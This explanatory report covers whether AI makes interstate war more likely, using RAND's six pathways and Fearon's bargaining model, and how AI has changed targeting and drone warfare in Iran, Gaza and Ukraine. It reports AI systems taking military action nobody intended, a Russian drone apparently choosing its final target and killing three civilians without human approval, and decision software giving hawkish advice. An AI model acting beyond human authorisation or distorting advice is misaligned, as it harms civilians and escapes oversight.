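# Whether AI Causes Wars or Changes How They Are Fought and What Is Contested in Them

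## What it means for AI to cause a war, and RAND's six pathways

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in drone footage, rank targets, guide weapons, manage supplies and prepare advice for commanders. Specialists in international security disagree about whether the technology also makes wars between states more likely. Prominent people have voiced this worry for about a decade. Elon Musk, for example, warned that the race for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, as the World Economic Forum (2018) recounted.

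In 2025, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, researchers at the US policy research organisation RAND, described six pathways by which AI might contribute to the start of a war. Their conclusion is in the title of their article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". They considered only interstate wars, meaning sustained armed conflict between the forces of two or more states, which leaves out civil war and terrorism.

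### Onset, conduct and stakes

The onset of a war is why and when it begins, its conduct is how the sides fight it, and its stakes are what they try to take, hold or destroy. AI can change any of these without changing the others. Better targeting software can speed up a bombing campaign without having influenced the decision to bomb. AI can also make a chip factory worth capturing in a war that began over a border.

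Much of the writing on military AI is about how wars are fought. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article on the institutions that automated systems depend on, criticises the habit of imagining "the weapons of tomorrow in the wars of today". A machine gun would be invaluable against an army of Greek hoplites, but a society that can build machine guns will seldom face one. The article argues that as an economy changes, states may come to fight over different things or for different reasons. RAND covers the fighting itself, and its lessons for the US military, in a separate study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026).

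In the strict sense, AI causes a war if the war would not have happened without it. On present evidence, the 2026 war between Iran and the United States does not meet this definition. Singer, who writes on military technology, reports in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that all parties used AI. American and Israeli forces used it to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects and assign thousands of strikes, and the Americans hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Yet Singer sees no link between the decision to go to war and the dangers that researchers on AI and war have studied. This judgement is provisional, because whether leaders would have ordered the attack without AI depends on what losses they expected and why, and records of those expectations seldom become public so soon after a war.

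In a looser sense, AI causes war if it raises the probability of war. Suppose, for illustration, that crises of a certain kind lead to war two times in a hundred, and that AI raises this to three. Over a hundred such crises, AI would account for one extra war on average. But if it made every decision slightly more likely to lead to war, nobody could identify which of the three wars was the extra one. The record would not reveal the change either, since a true rate of two in a hundred produces three or more wars in a hundred crises about a third of the time by chance. A near miss is relevant only to this looser claim, so a headline such as Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) could establish at most that AI raised the probability of war.

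How wars are fought and what is contested in them can still affect whether they start, by changing what leaders expect. A government that thinks AI will let it win a war quickly has a new reason to fight. Whether that reason is enough depends on why states go to war.

### Why states fight when a settlement would cost less

Much later work on the causes of war builds on the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from a puzzle. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the war produces and keeping what the fighting consumed. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they failed to agree.

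Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins the prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses an amount a from the fighting and B loses an amount b, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

A settlement would give A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers it to war if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, or equivalently if x is less than p + b. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b to fighting. The width of this bargaining range is a + b, the combined cost of the war they avoid.

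If the states are evenly matched, p is 0.5. If each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, so that a and b are both 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to each side, and any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off. In Fearon's own example, two players can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each, so both gain from any split that gives each player between $31 and $69.

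If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the bargaining range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. B must now give up more, but the range is as wide as before. The balance of power thus determines how much each side gets, and a change in it does not by itself explain a war. Fearon makes the same point against the common view that states fight whenever they expect to gain more than they lose, because each side may expect a net gain from war and still prefer some available bargain.

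The conduct of a war enters the model through leaders' forecasts of the fighting, which they use to estimate p, a and b. The stakes also affect a and b, because Fearon measures the costs of war against the value of winning. The same casualties weigh less when the prize is larger, so a technology that makes a territory more valuable narrows the bargaining range even if it changes nothing on the battlefield.

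Fearon allows three reasons why states may fight although such a range exists.

Private information is what a state's leaders know about their own forces, plans or resolve that their rival does not. It can hide the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, or eliminate it. Suppose A puts its own chance of victory at p and B puts its own at r. A will accept no less than p − a and B no less than r − b, so the prize can satisfy both only if p + r is no more than 1 + a + b. If the costs of war, a and b, are 0.1 each, two states that both rate their chances at 0.55 can still settle, but two that both rate them at 0.7 cannot. They cannot solve the problem by sharing information, because each gains from looking stronger or more determined than it is, so neither can trust what the other says. AI may make this worse. Singer points out that outsiders can count a rival's ships and tanks but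 can learn little about its AI beyond its data-centre capacity, and even less about how that AI would perform in battle.

A commitment problem exists when a state cannot bind itself to terms that it will later have the power to break. No court or police force can make states keep their promises. Fearon attributes preventive war, which a state begins to stop a rival from growing stronger, to this problem. The rising state would offer lasting concessions to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but the declining state has reason to doubt that those concessions will continue once the balance of power has shifted. The rival's growth makes war rational in such a case only because nothing guarantees that the rival will keep its promises.

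Indivisible stakes are prizes that the sides cannot share, such as a throne. Fearon finds this reason the least convincing. States can usually balance a deal by adding money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They could even draw lots. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are a form of commitment problem. The lottery example suggests why. Drawing lots would give each side its fair chance at the prize without a war, but the problem would be making the loser accept the result.

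The model treats each state as a single rational actor. It leaves out leaders whose biases distort their judgment, and leaders who gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon considers such private interests very important in practice but set them aside for that article. His account also doesn't predict which crises will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later reply to him, treats his conditions as necessary but insufficient and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, the looser sense of causation will often be the only one available. AI might make war more likely, but nobody could show afterwards that it had determined the outcome of a particular crisis.

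### The six pathways

RAND's summary of the article describes the pathways without mentioning Fearon, but each one either fits his account or falls outside it for a reason.

| Pathway | How it would lead to war | Place in Fearon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Balance-of-power shifts | AI gives a state large military or economic advantages, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression. | Private information, or a commitment problem if the lead will not last |
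| Preventive wars | Leaders fear that a rival will gain such advantages and attack to stop it. | Commitment problem |
| Lower costs of aggression | AI cuts the human and material costs of war, so attacking looks easier. | Narrows the range; needs one of the three reasons as well |
| Societal destabilisation | AI brings economic and social upheaval, and leaders deflect public frustration through aggression abroad. | Outside it: leaders' private interests |
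| Accidental actions | An AI system takes military action that nobody intended, and so starts or worsens a crisis. | Outside it: accident |
| Decision-making distortions | Software that supports leaders' decisions gives them wrong or very hawkish advice, and they miscalculate. | Outside it: misjudgement |

A shift in power leads to war only if something also prevents the two sides from settling. Suppose AI raises A's chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.8, while the costs of war remain 0.1 for each side. A will now accept no share below 0.7. If B knows of the change, it will concede up to 0.9, and the two can settle. If B still believes the sides are even, it will concede at most 0.6, and no offer satisfies both. The danger in this case comes from an advantage that the rival doubts or cannot see. If A instead expects to lose its lead, it has little reason to trust B to keep making concessions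 after catching up, and may prefer to fight while it is ahead.

Lowering the costs of war similarly doesn't rule out a peaceful settlement. If the costs fall from 0.1 to 0.02 for each side, the range for evenly matched states shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52, but some peaceful split is still better for both than war, as it is whenever fighting has any cost. The danger is that small errors in judging the odds can now prevent a settlement. Two states that each put their chances of winning at 0.53 would have settled easily at the old costs, but at the new ones no split is acceptable to both.

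Writers on power shifts and preventive war often focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), because a modest improvement in software would hardly be worth a war. AGI is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, leaves the definition to each contributor. It reports that most described a system able to do valuable or important tasks at or above human level, across a general range of work and with some autonomy. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the prospect of such a system could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival.

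The prospect of an AI capability can matter even if the technology disappoints. Mueller, who co-wrote the six pathways, stresses in the 2025 collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AI can do. A state might attack because it feared that its rival would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces in a single blow, even if this was impossible. In Fearon's terms, leaders act on their own estimates of p.

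If AI turns public anger into foreign aggression, it does so because the leader's interests differ from the country's. A war whose damage to the nation equals a tenth of the prize's value may not hurt an embattled president at all, or may even keep that president in office. The bargaining range between the two countries still exists, but the leader doesn't want to find a settlement within it.

An accident involves no decision to fight, so on its own it gives neither side a reason to prefer war to a settlement. It becomes a war only if someone decides to answer it with force. Private information may then matter, because a government whose drone has sunk a ship will call it a malfunction whether or not it was one.

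Bad advice can produce the same false confidence that Fearon's model allows for, but for a different reason. His rational states disagree because they have different information. If two governments have the same facts but their software draws different conclusions, the cause is faulty reasoning, which Fearon counts as bounded rationality and leaves aside. Better reasoning could correct that kind of error, but a rival could still deliberately conceal information.

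None of the six pathways depends on indivisible stakes. The closest candidate is a winner-take-all race for AGI, and Singer finds that policymakers tend to see AI dominance as all or nothing. By Powell's argument, even this is a commitment problem, because the winner could share the gains but the loser could not enforce a promise to do so. AI is a source of strength, upheaval or error in these pathways, and none involves a war fought to seize AI assets such as chips or data centres.

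### RAND's verdict and the evidence for it

RAND concludes that these scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. It expects the forces that have restrained past conflicts to continue. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises reduce the risk further. This conclusion does not rule out smaller wars, or AI as one of several contributing causes. RAND's summary does not rank the pathways by credibility, although Burdette and Mueller have each written a separate paper on preventive attack.

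Each restraint works better against some pathways than others. Crisis management and human oversight mainly reduce the risk of war from accidents and bad advice. Nuclear deterrence reduces the risk from power shifts, preventive attack and cheap aggression, because the threat of nuclear retaliation makes a and b enormous whatever AI does to conventional forces. In the 2025 collection, Fearon argued that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. That protection is much weaker for a state without nuclear weapons, so the verdict is more secure for a war between the United States and China than for one between a nuclear power and a weaker country.

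RAND reasons from historical analogy and necessary conditions, examining what kept earlier crises from becoming wars and what would have to go wrong for a pathway to lead to one. It offers no statistical estimate. Interstate wars are rare, and very few have begun since capable AI appeared. The opposing case has the same weakness. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that claims about AI's destabilising effects have rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames designed to give perspective, none of which tests them. With so few cases, much depends on whether the restraints that worked in earlier crises remain as strong once AI is involved. Those crises cannot settle that, because people managed them without AI.

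### Where researchers disagree

On one view, politics starts wars and AI changes how states fight them. CNAS, another Washington think tank, published an early version of this view in 2018, comparing AI with electricity and the combustion engine. On this comparison, AI's effect on war depends on how militaries and governments use it. Singer adds that political leaders are confident in their own judgement and will not hand a machine the most important decision of their lives. Yet he also thinks AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, by feeding an arms race, encouraging miscalculation and enabling weapons that leave leaders less time to think. These two claims are compatible, because AI can change the expectations on which leaders base their decisions even if humans make every decision.

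Some researchers who think AI raises the risk of war point to shifts in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasons to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and finds a significant risk of war, mostly from commitment problems. The post calls this pre-emptive war, but political scientists usually keep that term for an attack on an enemy who seems about to strike, and call a war to stop a rival's rise preventive. Other researchers point to faulty judgement. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing systems could bring on a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, flooding them with information in a crisis and speeding up escalation. If they are right, AI weakens the oversight and crisis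 management that RAND's verdict relies on.

A smaller group expects AI to make war less likely in some respects. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps places the main danger in the years before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals have or intend. She thinks AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is the problem, because hurried competitors cut corners on safety and security. Their disagreement depends largely on whether states racing each other would ever be open. Private information causes wars because governments have reasons not to share it, and a race gives them more reasons.

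Better prediction would not solve commitment problems either, but some more modest uses of AI might help with them. *How AI Is Changing War and Peace* (Williams, 2026) lists ceasefire monitoring among the ways AI can support peacebuilding, along with crisis forecasting and help with scenario planning in negotiations. A state that can detect a breach early risks less by trusting its rival's promise, provided it can still defend itself when the breach happens.

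## How AI has changed the conduct of war

Modern armed forces collect far more data than their analysts can examine. In 2017 the US Department of Defense began Project Maven, which at first used software to recognise objects in drone footage. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) attributes the project to the excess of data, which left commanders short of information. In 2026 American forces chose targets in Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform that grew out of the project and was built by the US software company Palantir.

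### From sensor to strike

The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix (establish an exact position), track, target, engage and assess. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists AI tools in Maven for most of these steps.

The first three steps depend on sensor data. Maven combines video, radar, intercepted signals and older intelligence records on one screen, and its software detects, classifies and tracks objects. Targeting means deciding whether to strike an object and with what. Software proposes and ranks courses of action, matches targets with available aircraft or missiles, and estimates the harm to civilians. A human then approves or rejects the strike. After a strike, software helps analysts judge the damage.

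Militaries have recently begun using large language models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven. According to RUSI, it remains unclear how closely people supervised these tools in Iran. Several Western militaries ask for "appropriate" human judgement, a standard that does not require a human to control every action.

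Most published data on speed are counts of strikes, not timings of the separate steps. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, John Arquilla, a long-time American defence analyst, converts a strike count into a decision time. US and Israeli forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the war, which he says left just under three minutes to consider each one. The table shows the same calculation for his figures and for two first-day totals from Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*.

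| Campaign or goal | Targets struck | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, first 24 hours, 1991 | over 150 | under 10 minutes |
| Iran, first 24 hours, 2026 | over 1,000 | under 90 seconds |
| Iran, opening weeks, 2026 | about 500 a day | about 3 minutes |
| US Air Force's "Dragon" goal | 1,000 an hour | under 4 seconds |

These intervals would equal decision times only if one team vetted every target in turn, around the clock. If a hundred teams shared 500 targets a day, each team could spend nearly five hours on each one. Targets struck on the first day may also have been found much earlier, since planners can keep lists of fixed sites for years before a war.

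The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, shows the danger of such lists. It killed at least 150 people, most of them children. American targeting data still showed the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, years after the two had separated. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) cites a US inquiry for this finding and adds that officials blamed the old data, not the technology. A United Nations fact-finding mission called the attack a likely war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

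RUSI also considers the strike a human error, probably made worse by cuts to the offices that work to limit civilian harm, though it thinks AI tools almost certainly had some part in the preparations. Arquilla blames haste, since nobody compared the record with recent satellite images. These explanations are compatible, because software can let a force act on more records than its staff have time to recheck, even though it did not make this record out of date.

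Israel used AI to produce large numbers of targets in Gaza, in a war against an armed group rather than another state. One system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb. Another, Lavender, reportedly listed some 37,000 people as potential targets. Humans formally approved the strikes, but decisions that once took minutes or hours were made in seconds, according to IE University's *When AI Goes to War*.

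Arquilla sees the tens of thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza as a sign that people defer to the software. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to scrutinize a machine's output less than the same claim from a person. But the death toll cannot establish that people deferred. Israeli intelligence sources cited by Moffett said the army's rules tolerated significant civilian deaths for a strike on one senior militant. Under such rules, an officer could check a recommendation carefully and still approve an attack that killed many bystanders.

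Iran seems to have relied partly on commercial services. Before the war, the Shanghai company MizarVision published satellite images in which AI had labelled American fighters in Israel, radar aircraft in Saudi Arabia and air-defence batteries in Jordan. Iran later attacked several of the sites the company had shown, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. This does not prove that Iran used the images, and IE University says that the satellite systems Iran reportedly used were not themselves AI-powered. If Iran did use the images, a state with few satellites of its own could get useful targeting information without building a system like Maven.

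### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the most visible change has been in how weapons reach their targets. Human pilots were still flying most drones remotely when Scharre (2024) described the war in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*. Such drones are useless without a radio link, so both sides jammed the links. Autonomy offers a way around jamming because onboard software can finish the attack after the link fails.

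Software that guides drones on their final approach also saves labour. Arquilla reports that Ukraine has thousands more drones than trained operators. One operator may therefore direct several drones towards the battle area, identify and choose the targets, then leave the final approach to the software.

A Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 appears to have selected its final target without human approval. The Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The news site Meduza (2026), summarising a *New York Times* investigation, describes how Ukrainian experts think the drone worked. Before launch, an operator programmed it to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. Terrain images stored on board helped it stay on course. On arrival, its software searched for a type of object it had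 been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steered the drone into it.

Investigators found a video camera and an Nvidia minicomputer, which costs a few hundred dollars, in the Russian drone, but no antenna. It had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Blast damage does not explain the missing antennas, because some of the Russian AI drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. However, a missing antenna does not prove that a drone is autonomous, because both sides also steer some drones through fibre-optic cable. The computer's unencrypted code is stronger evidence of autonomy, because experts said it showed the kinds of target the drone could recognise.

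Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side of the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article did not show the one that killed the three civilians. In Moffett's slightly different account, the drone was searching for fuel canisters, miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people running for shelter. If so, the deaths came from a navigation error as well as from the lack of human approval.

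A Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians may have caused the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, according to experts cited in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Nvidia does not sell the drone's minicomputer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets. Such attacks are still experimental. Ukraine says that Russia has tested autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukrainian forces are testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, so far without reported deaths. As late as August 2026, Meduza wrote that armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets that an operator had already picked.

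### RAND's four competitions

The current wars show what AI does at particular steps of an attack. To examine how it might change warfare more broadly, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and five colleagues at RAND (2026) analysed four competitions that recur in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Two of the seven, Burdette and Mueller, also helped write the work on the six pathways.

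RAND expects AI to favour quantity over quality. Its reasoning, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, starts from the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, which calculates a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force both has more units shooting and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

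One RAND example compares 300 excellent autonomous fighters with 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. A side's strength is the lethality of each aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft, so the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. By this calculation, the drones win with about 300 still in the air.

A ninefold advantage in quality thus makes up for only a threefold disadvantage in numbers. RAND takes the ninefold figure from the German Me 262 jet of 1945, which had about that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. RAND regards this as roughly the most any side could achieve against a sophisticated rival.

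A larger force used to cost more in total, which made building one less attractive. Robotic aircraft can be cheaper because they need no cockpit, life support or pilot training, and a military can store them for years like missiles. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s.

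The result depends heavily on how the two sides meet. The square law assumes that all aircraft can fire at one another throughout the battle. If the fighters could instead catch the drones in small groups and lose one aircraft for every nine they shot down, they would destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 fighters. Better sensors and longer-range missiles might let them do this. The war in Ukraine offers some support for RAND's prediction, since cheap drones there have destroyed Russian equipment worth millions. But humans flew most of those drones, so they are better evidence about cheap precision weapons than about AI.

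Some writers expect AI to end the fog of war, the uncertainty in which commanders act, but RAND thinks AI may increase it because forces can also use AI to hide. RAND imagines "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, send fake radio traffic and schedule troop movements for times when no satellite is overhead. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks also raised the idea, and warned that sensor data could become so full of fakes that neither AI nor human analysts could make sense of it.

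RAND's case rests partly on the fact that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is a limited objection, because it concerns the hardest cases and a commander often needs only a good guess. RAND's stronger argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

China's armed forces are preparing to deceive enemy AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes troops learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed an opponent's systems bad data. The troops also practise noticing when their own machines are wrong. How well these methods work against a capable enemy will remain uncertain until someone uses them in a war.

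RAND expects mission command, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to reach them, to survive the adoption of AI. It does not expect AI to lead to a single headquarters directing everything, or to scattered units acting entirely on their own. Headquarters and front-line units each have information the other lacks, and faster processing at both levels does not remove this difference.

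Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, treat the difference as a strength. They propose using AI to condense reports going up the chain of command and to turn decisions into short guidance going down it. Both arguments depend on messages getting through. Where jamming cuts off a drone, its designers must give it more autonomy or accept that it will fail, so electronic warfare encourages decentralisation, at least in the smallest units.

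**Cyber offence against cyber defence.** Attackers currently have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect all their code. RAND thinks AI could reduce this advantage by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws. But the AI systems would themselves become targets, and an intruder who took over an AI security monitor might gain access to the whole network. Most of the benefit would come from fixing software before a war rather than during combat.

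Based on these four predictions, RAND advises the US military to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. It expects the advantage to go to the side that reorganises best, not necessarily the one with the best algorithms. Reorganising may be harder than buying the technology. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks to adoption, using autonomous drones as the test case.

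### Tempo and results in Iran

RUSI writes that the United States carried out precision strikes in Iran at a higher rate than ever before in its modern history. Moffett writes that American forces bombed more targets in the first 100 hours than the coalition against the Islamic State group had in more than six months. RUSI thinks AI made this pace possible. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from AI, because the campaign also combined two air forces and drew on decades of improvement in guided weapons.

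It is more doubtful whether the faster pace improved the result. By August 2026, after five months of intermittent fighting, the Iranian government was still in power. The Strait of Hormuz had been open when the war began, but shipping through it was still severely restricted.

Arquilla argues in *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (2026) that bombing an enemy's homeland has seldom won a war on its own and that AI has not changed this. He made the argument in April and expanded it in August. American bombing flattened North Korean cities, but the Korean War ended in a draw. The United States dropped more bombs by weight on North Vietnam than had fallen on Nazi Germany, but still lost the war. In 2001 the Taliban held out through weeks of strategic bombing and fell only when aircraft began to support Afghan fighters on the ground. Air Force generals and Pentagon officials have told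 Arquilla that they hope AI will solve this problem, but he thinks it only speeds up the same mistaken strategy.

He is much more hopeful about AI in direct support of troops and ships. In a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning, a small force that used AI to manage all its reconnaissance beat a far larger attacker that relied on human decisions. In 2020 an AI pilot won all five simulated dogfights against a graduate of the Air Force's elite weapons school. His main evidence from a real war comes from Ukraine, where he says AI drones helped slow the Russian advance until it gained less ground per day than the British did at the Somme in 1916. This evidence is suggestive, but piloted drones, mines and artillery also slow an attacker, and he does not separate their effects from those of AI.

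Just Security's article is the most useful contrasting account because it gives air power more credit and explains the failure differently. American forces quickly gained air supremacy, so Iran could do little to interfere with their flights, and they substantially degraded Iran's military capabilities. Iran's leaders did not give way, but the campaign's aims also kept changing. At various times American and Israeli leaders appeared to want to destroy missiles and ships, change the regime or reopen the strait. The United States was also using a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy, so it would be a mistake to credit or blame air power alone.

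On this reading, the early strikes disrupted Iran's command faster than it could respond, but nobody was ready to follow them with another operation that could turn the disruption into a political gain. In the opening attack, the Americans also found and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This meant the attackers had carried out their strongest threat before any bargaining had begun, and the regime could see that it was fighting for survival. Better targeting gave the Americans no control over who replaced Khamenei, and his son, who succeeded him, is thought to be at least as hardline.

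The article draws on the political scientist Robert Pape's study of more than 30 bombing campaigns, which found that bombing works best when it convinces an enemy that its military plan cannot succeed. Iran's plan was difficult to defeat this way because it required only a credible threat to ships in the strait, which Iran could maintain with mines, small boats and mobile missiles. American strikes reportedly destroyed much of this arsenal without making the passage safe. That outcome also fits RAND's expectation that cheap, dispersed forces will be hard to eliminate, although it did not test whether AI helps such forces hide.

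The two assessments disagree mainly about the cause of the outcome. Arquilla blames a long-standing faith in bombing, while Just Security puts more weight on unclear aims and the lack of a plan to use early success. Neither can show what the same campaign would have achieved without AI. AI may have helped destroy more equipment or kept aircrews safer, which would be real results even in a war that failed politically.

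AI also increased the supply of targets faster than the supply of weapons. By August, American stocks of munitions and interceptors were running low. The Air Force's goal is 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a force would strike as many targets in half an hour as American and Israeli forces hit in a day in the opening weeks of the war. Few militaries could sustain this for long. AI now also helps with supply and maintenance, which may help more in a long campaign than even faster targeting.

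### Speed, cost and confidence before a war

In Fearon's terms, speed could change leaders' estimates of their chance of winning and the costs of fighting. Just Security's account suggests that the shock of a fast attack is greatest at the start, before the enemy adapts and the attacker runs low on munitions. If AI makes the first day more destructive, a government that expects to be attacked has more reason to strike first, because waiting becomes more dangerous. Speed would matter most in a crisis between two states whose forces are both vulnerable to surprise, and less where the victim can withstand the first attack and keep fighting, as Iran did.

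IE University argues that cheaper weapons could make leaders more willing to use force, since they put fewer soldiers and less money at risk. But defenders can buy them too. Ukrainian drones have slowed Russia's advance, and Iran used inexpensive weapons to keep a strait closed against a far richer enemy. A government that considers only what it saves by using such weapons will underestimate its losses in the war.

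AI is most likely to affect the decision to go to war by making leaders more confident of success, because they can act on that confidence whether or not it is justified. The Stimson Center argues that President Trump expected to achieve very large goals in Iran with air power alone, and that analysts who promised a short war encouraged him. If so, he greatly overrated his chances. No public evidence shows that AI made him overconfident, and similar hopes long predate AI. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in 1921 that aircraft could defeat a country without a ground campaign.

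AI could still strengthen hopes of a quick war, because a count of targets hit is available within hours and looks like progress, while the political result may take months to appear. A leader who has seen software find a thousand targets in a day may conclude that the next war will also be quick. The war in Iran is a reason to doubt that conclusion, provided that those who study it look at what happened after the first day.

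## Chips, data centres and models as targets and prizes of war

The Maven Smart System, which American forces used to choose targets in Iran, runs on computers owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Cloud companies rent out computing power from their own data centres, and armed forces have become large customers. Ukraine runs Delta, its battlefield management system, on a public cloud, and Israel used cloud-based AI in Gaza, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The US military's main cloud contract is worth $9 billion and covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, argue that militaries depend on these companies because sensors now produce more data than militaries could process on their own servers.

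An enemy that cannot match such software may try to destroy the chips and data centres that train and run it. Very few factories make advanced chips. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association found in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021) that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processor chips in 2019 and South Korea had the rest. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but each new factory takes years to build.

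Data centres are more numerous than chip factories, but they are easy to find and hard to protect. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes them as large, fixed and expensive sites that depend on local power, water and data cables. An attacker can therefore disable one without hitting the building. A single strike hurts every organisation that rents space there, and companies are concentrating more computing power in fewer places, such as an 11-gigawatt site in Texas. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), data centre owners prepare for hackers and natural disasters but not for missiles.

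### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS data centre damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the two UAE sites on purpose, because its drones were precise enough to hit buildings that large. The Bahrain case is less clear, since the drone may have had another target.

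AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres. The zones are far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. The strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline. They damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. Banking, payment and food-delivery apps stopped working for many people in the UAE. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took that whole region offline.

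At the end of April, Amazon still expected to restore its services within several months, but on 15 September it gave up on part of them. According to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. In Bahrain, the damage had spread across more zones than the system's backups could withstand. Most customers had already moved to other regions, so the strikes did more lasting harm to the sites than to the organisations that used them.

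Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) gave more than one reason for these attacks. It first told state media that it had wanted to identify the data centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. By 31 March it was accusing American technology companies of helping to design and track assassinations. *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reported that the IRGC had named 18 firms as targets, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Intel and Oracle. An Iranian news agency had published an earlier list that also included Amazon and Nvidia. An attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month after the first strikes.

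Some of the IRGC's later claims are doubtful. On 21 July it said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Neither Amazon, Bahrain nor the United States confirmed this, and AWS's status page showed no new damage, according to BTW Media. AWS's Bahrain region was already out of service, so outsiders had little means of checking the claim.

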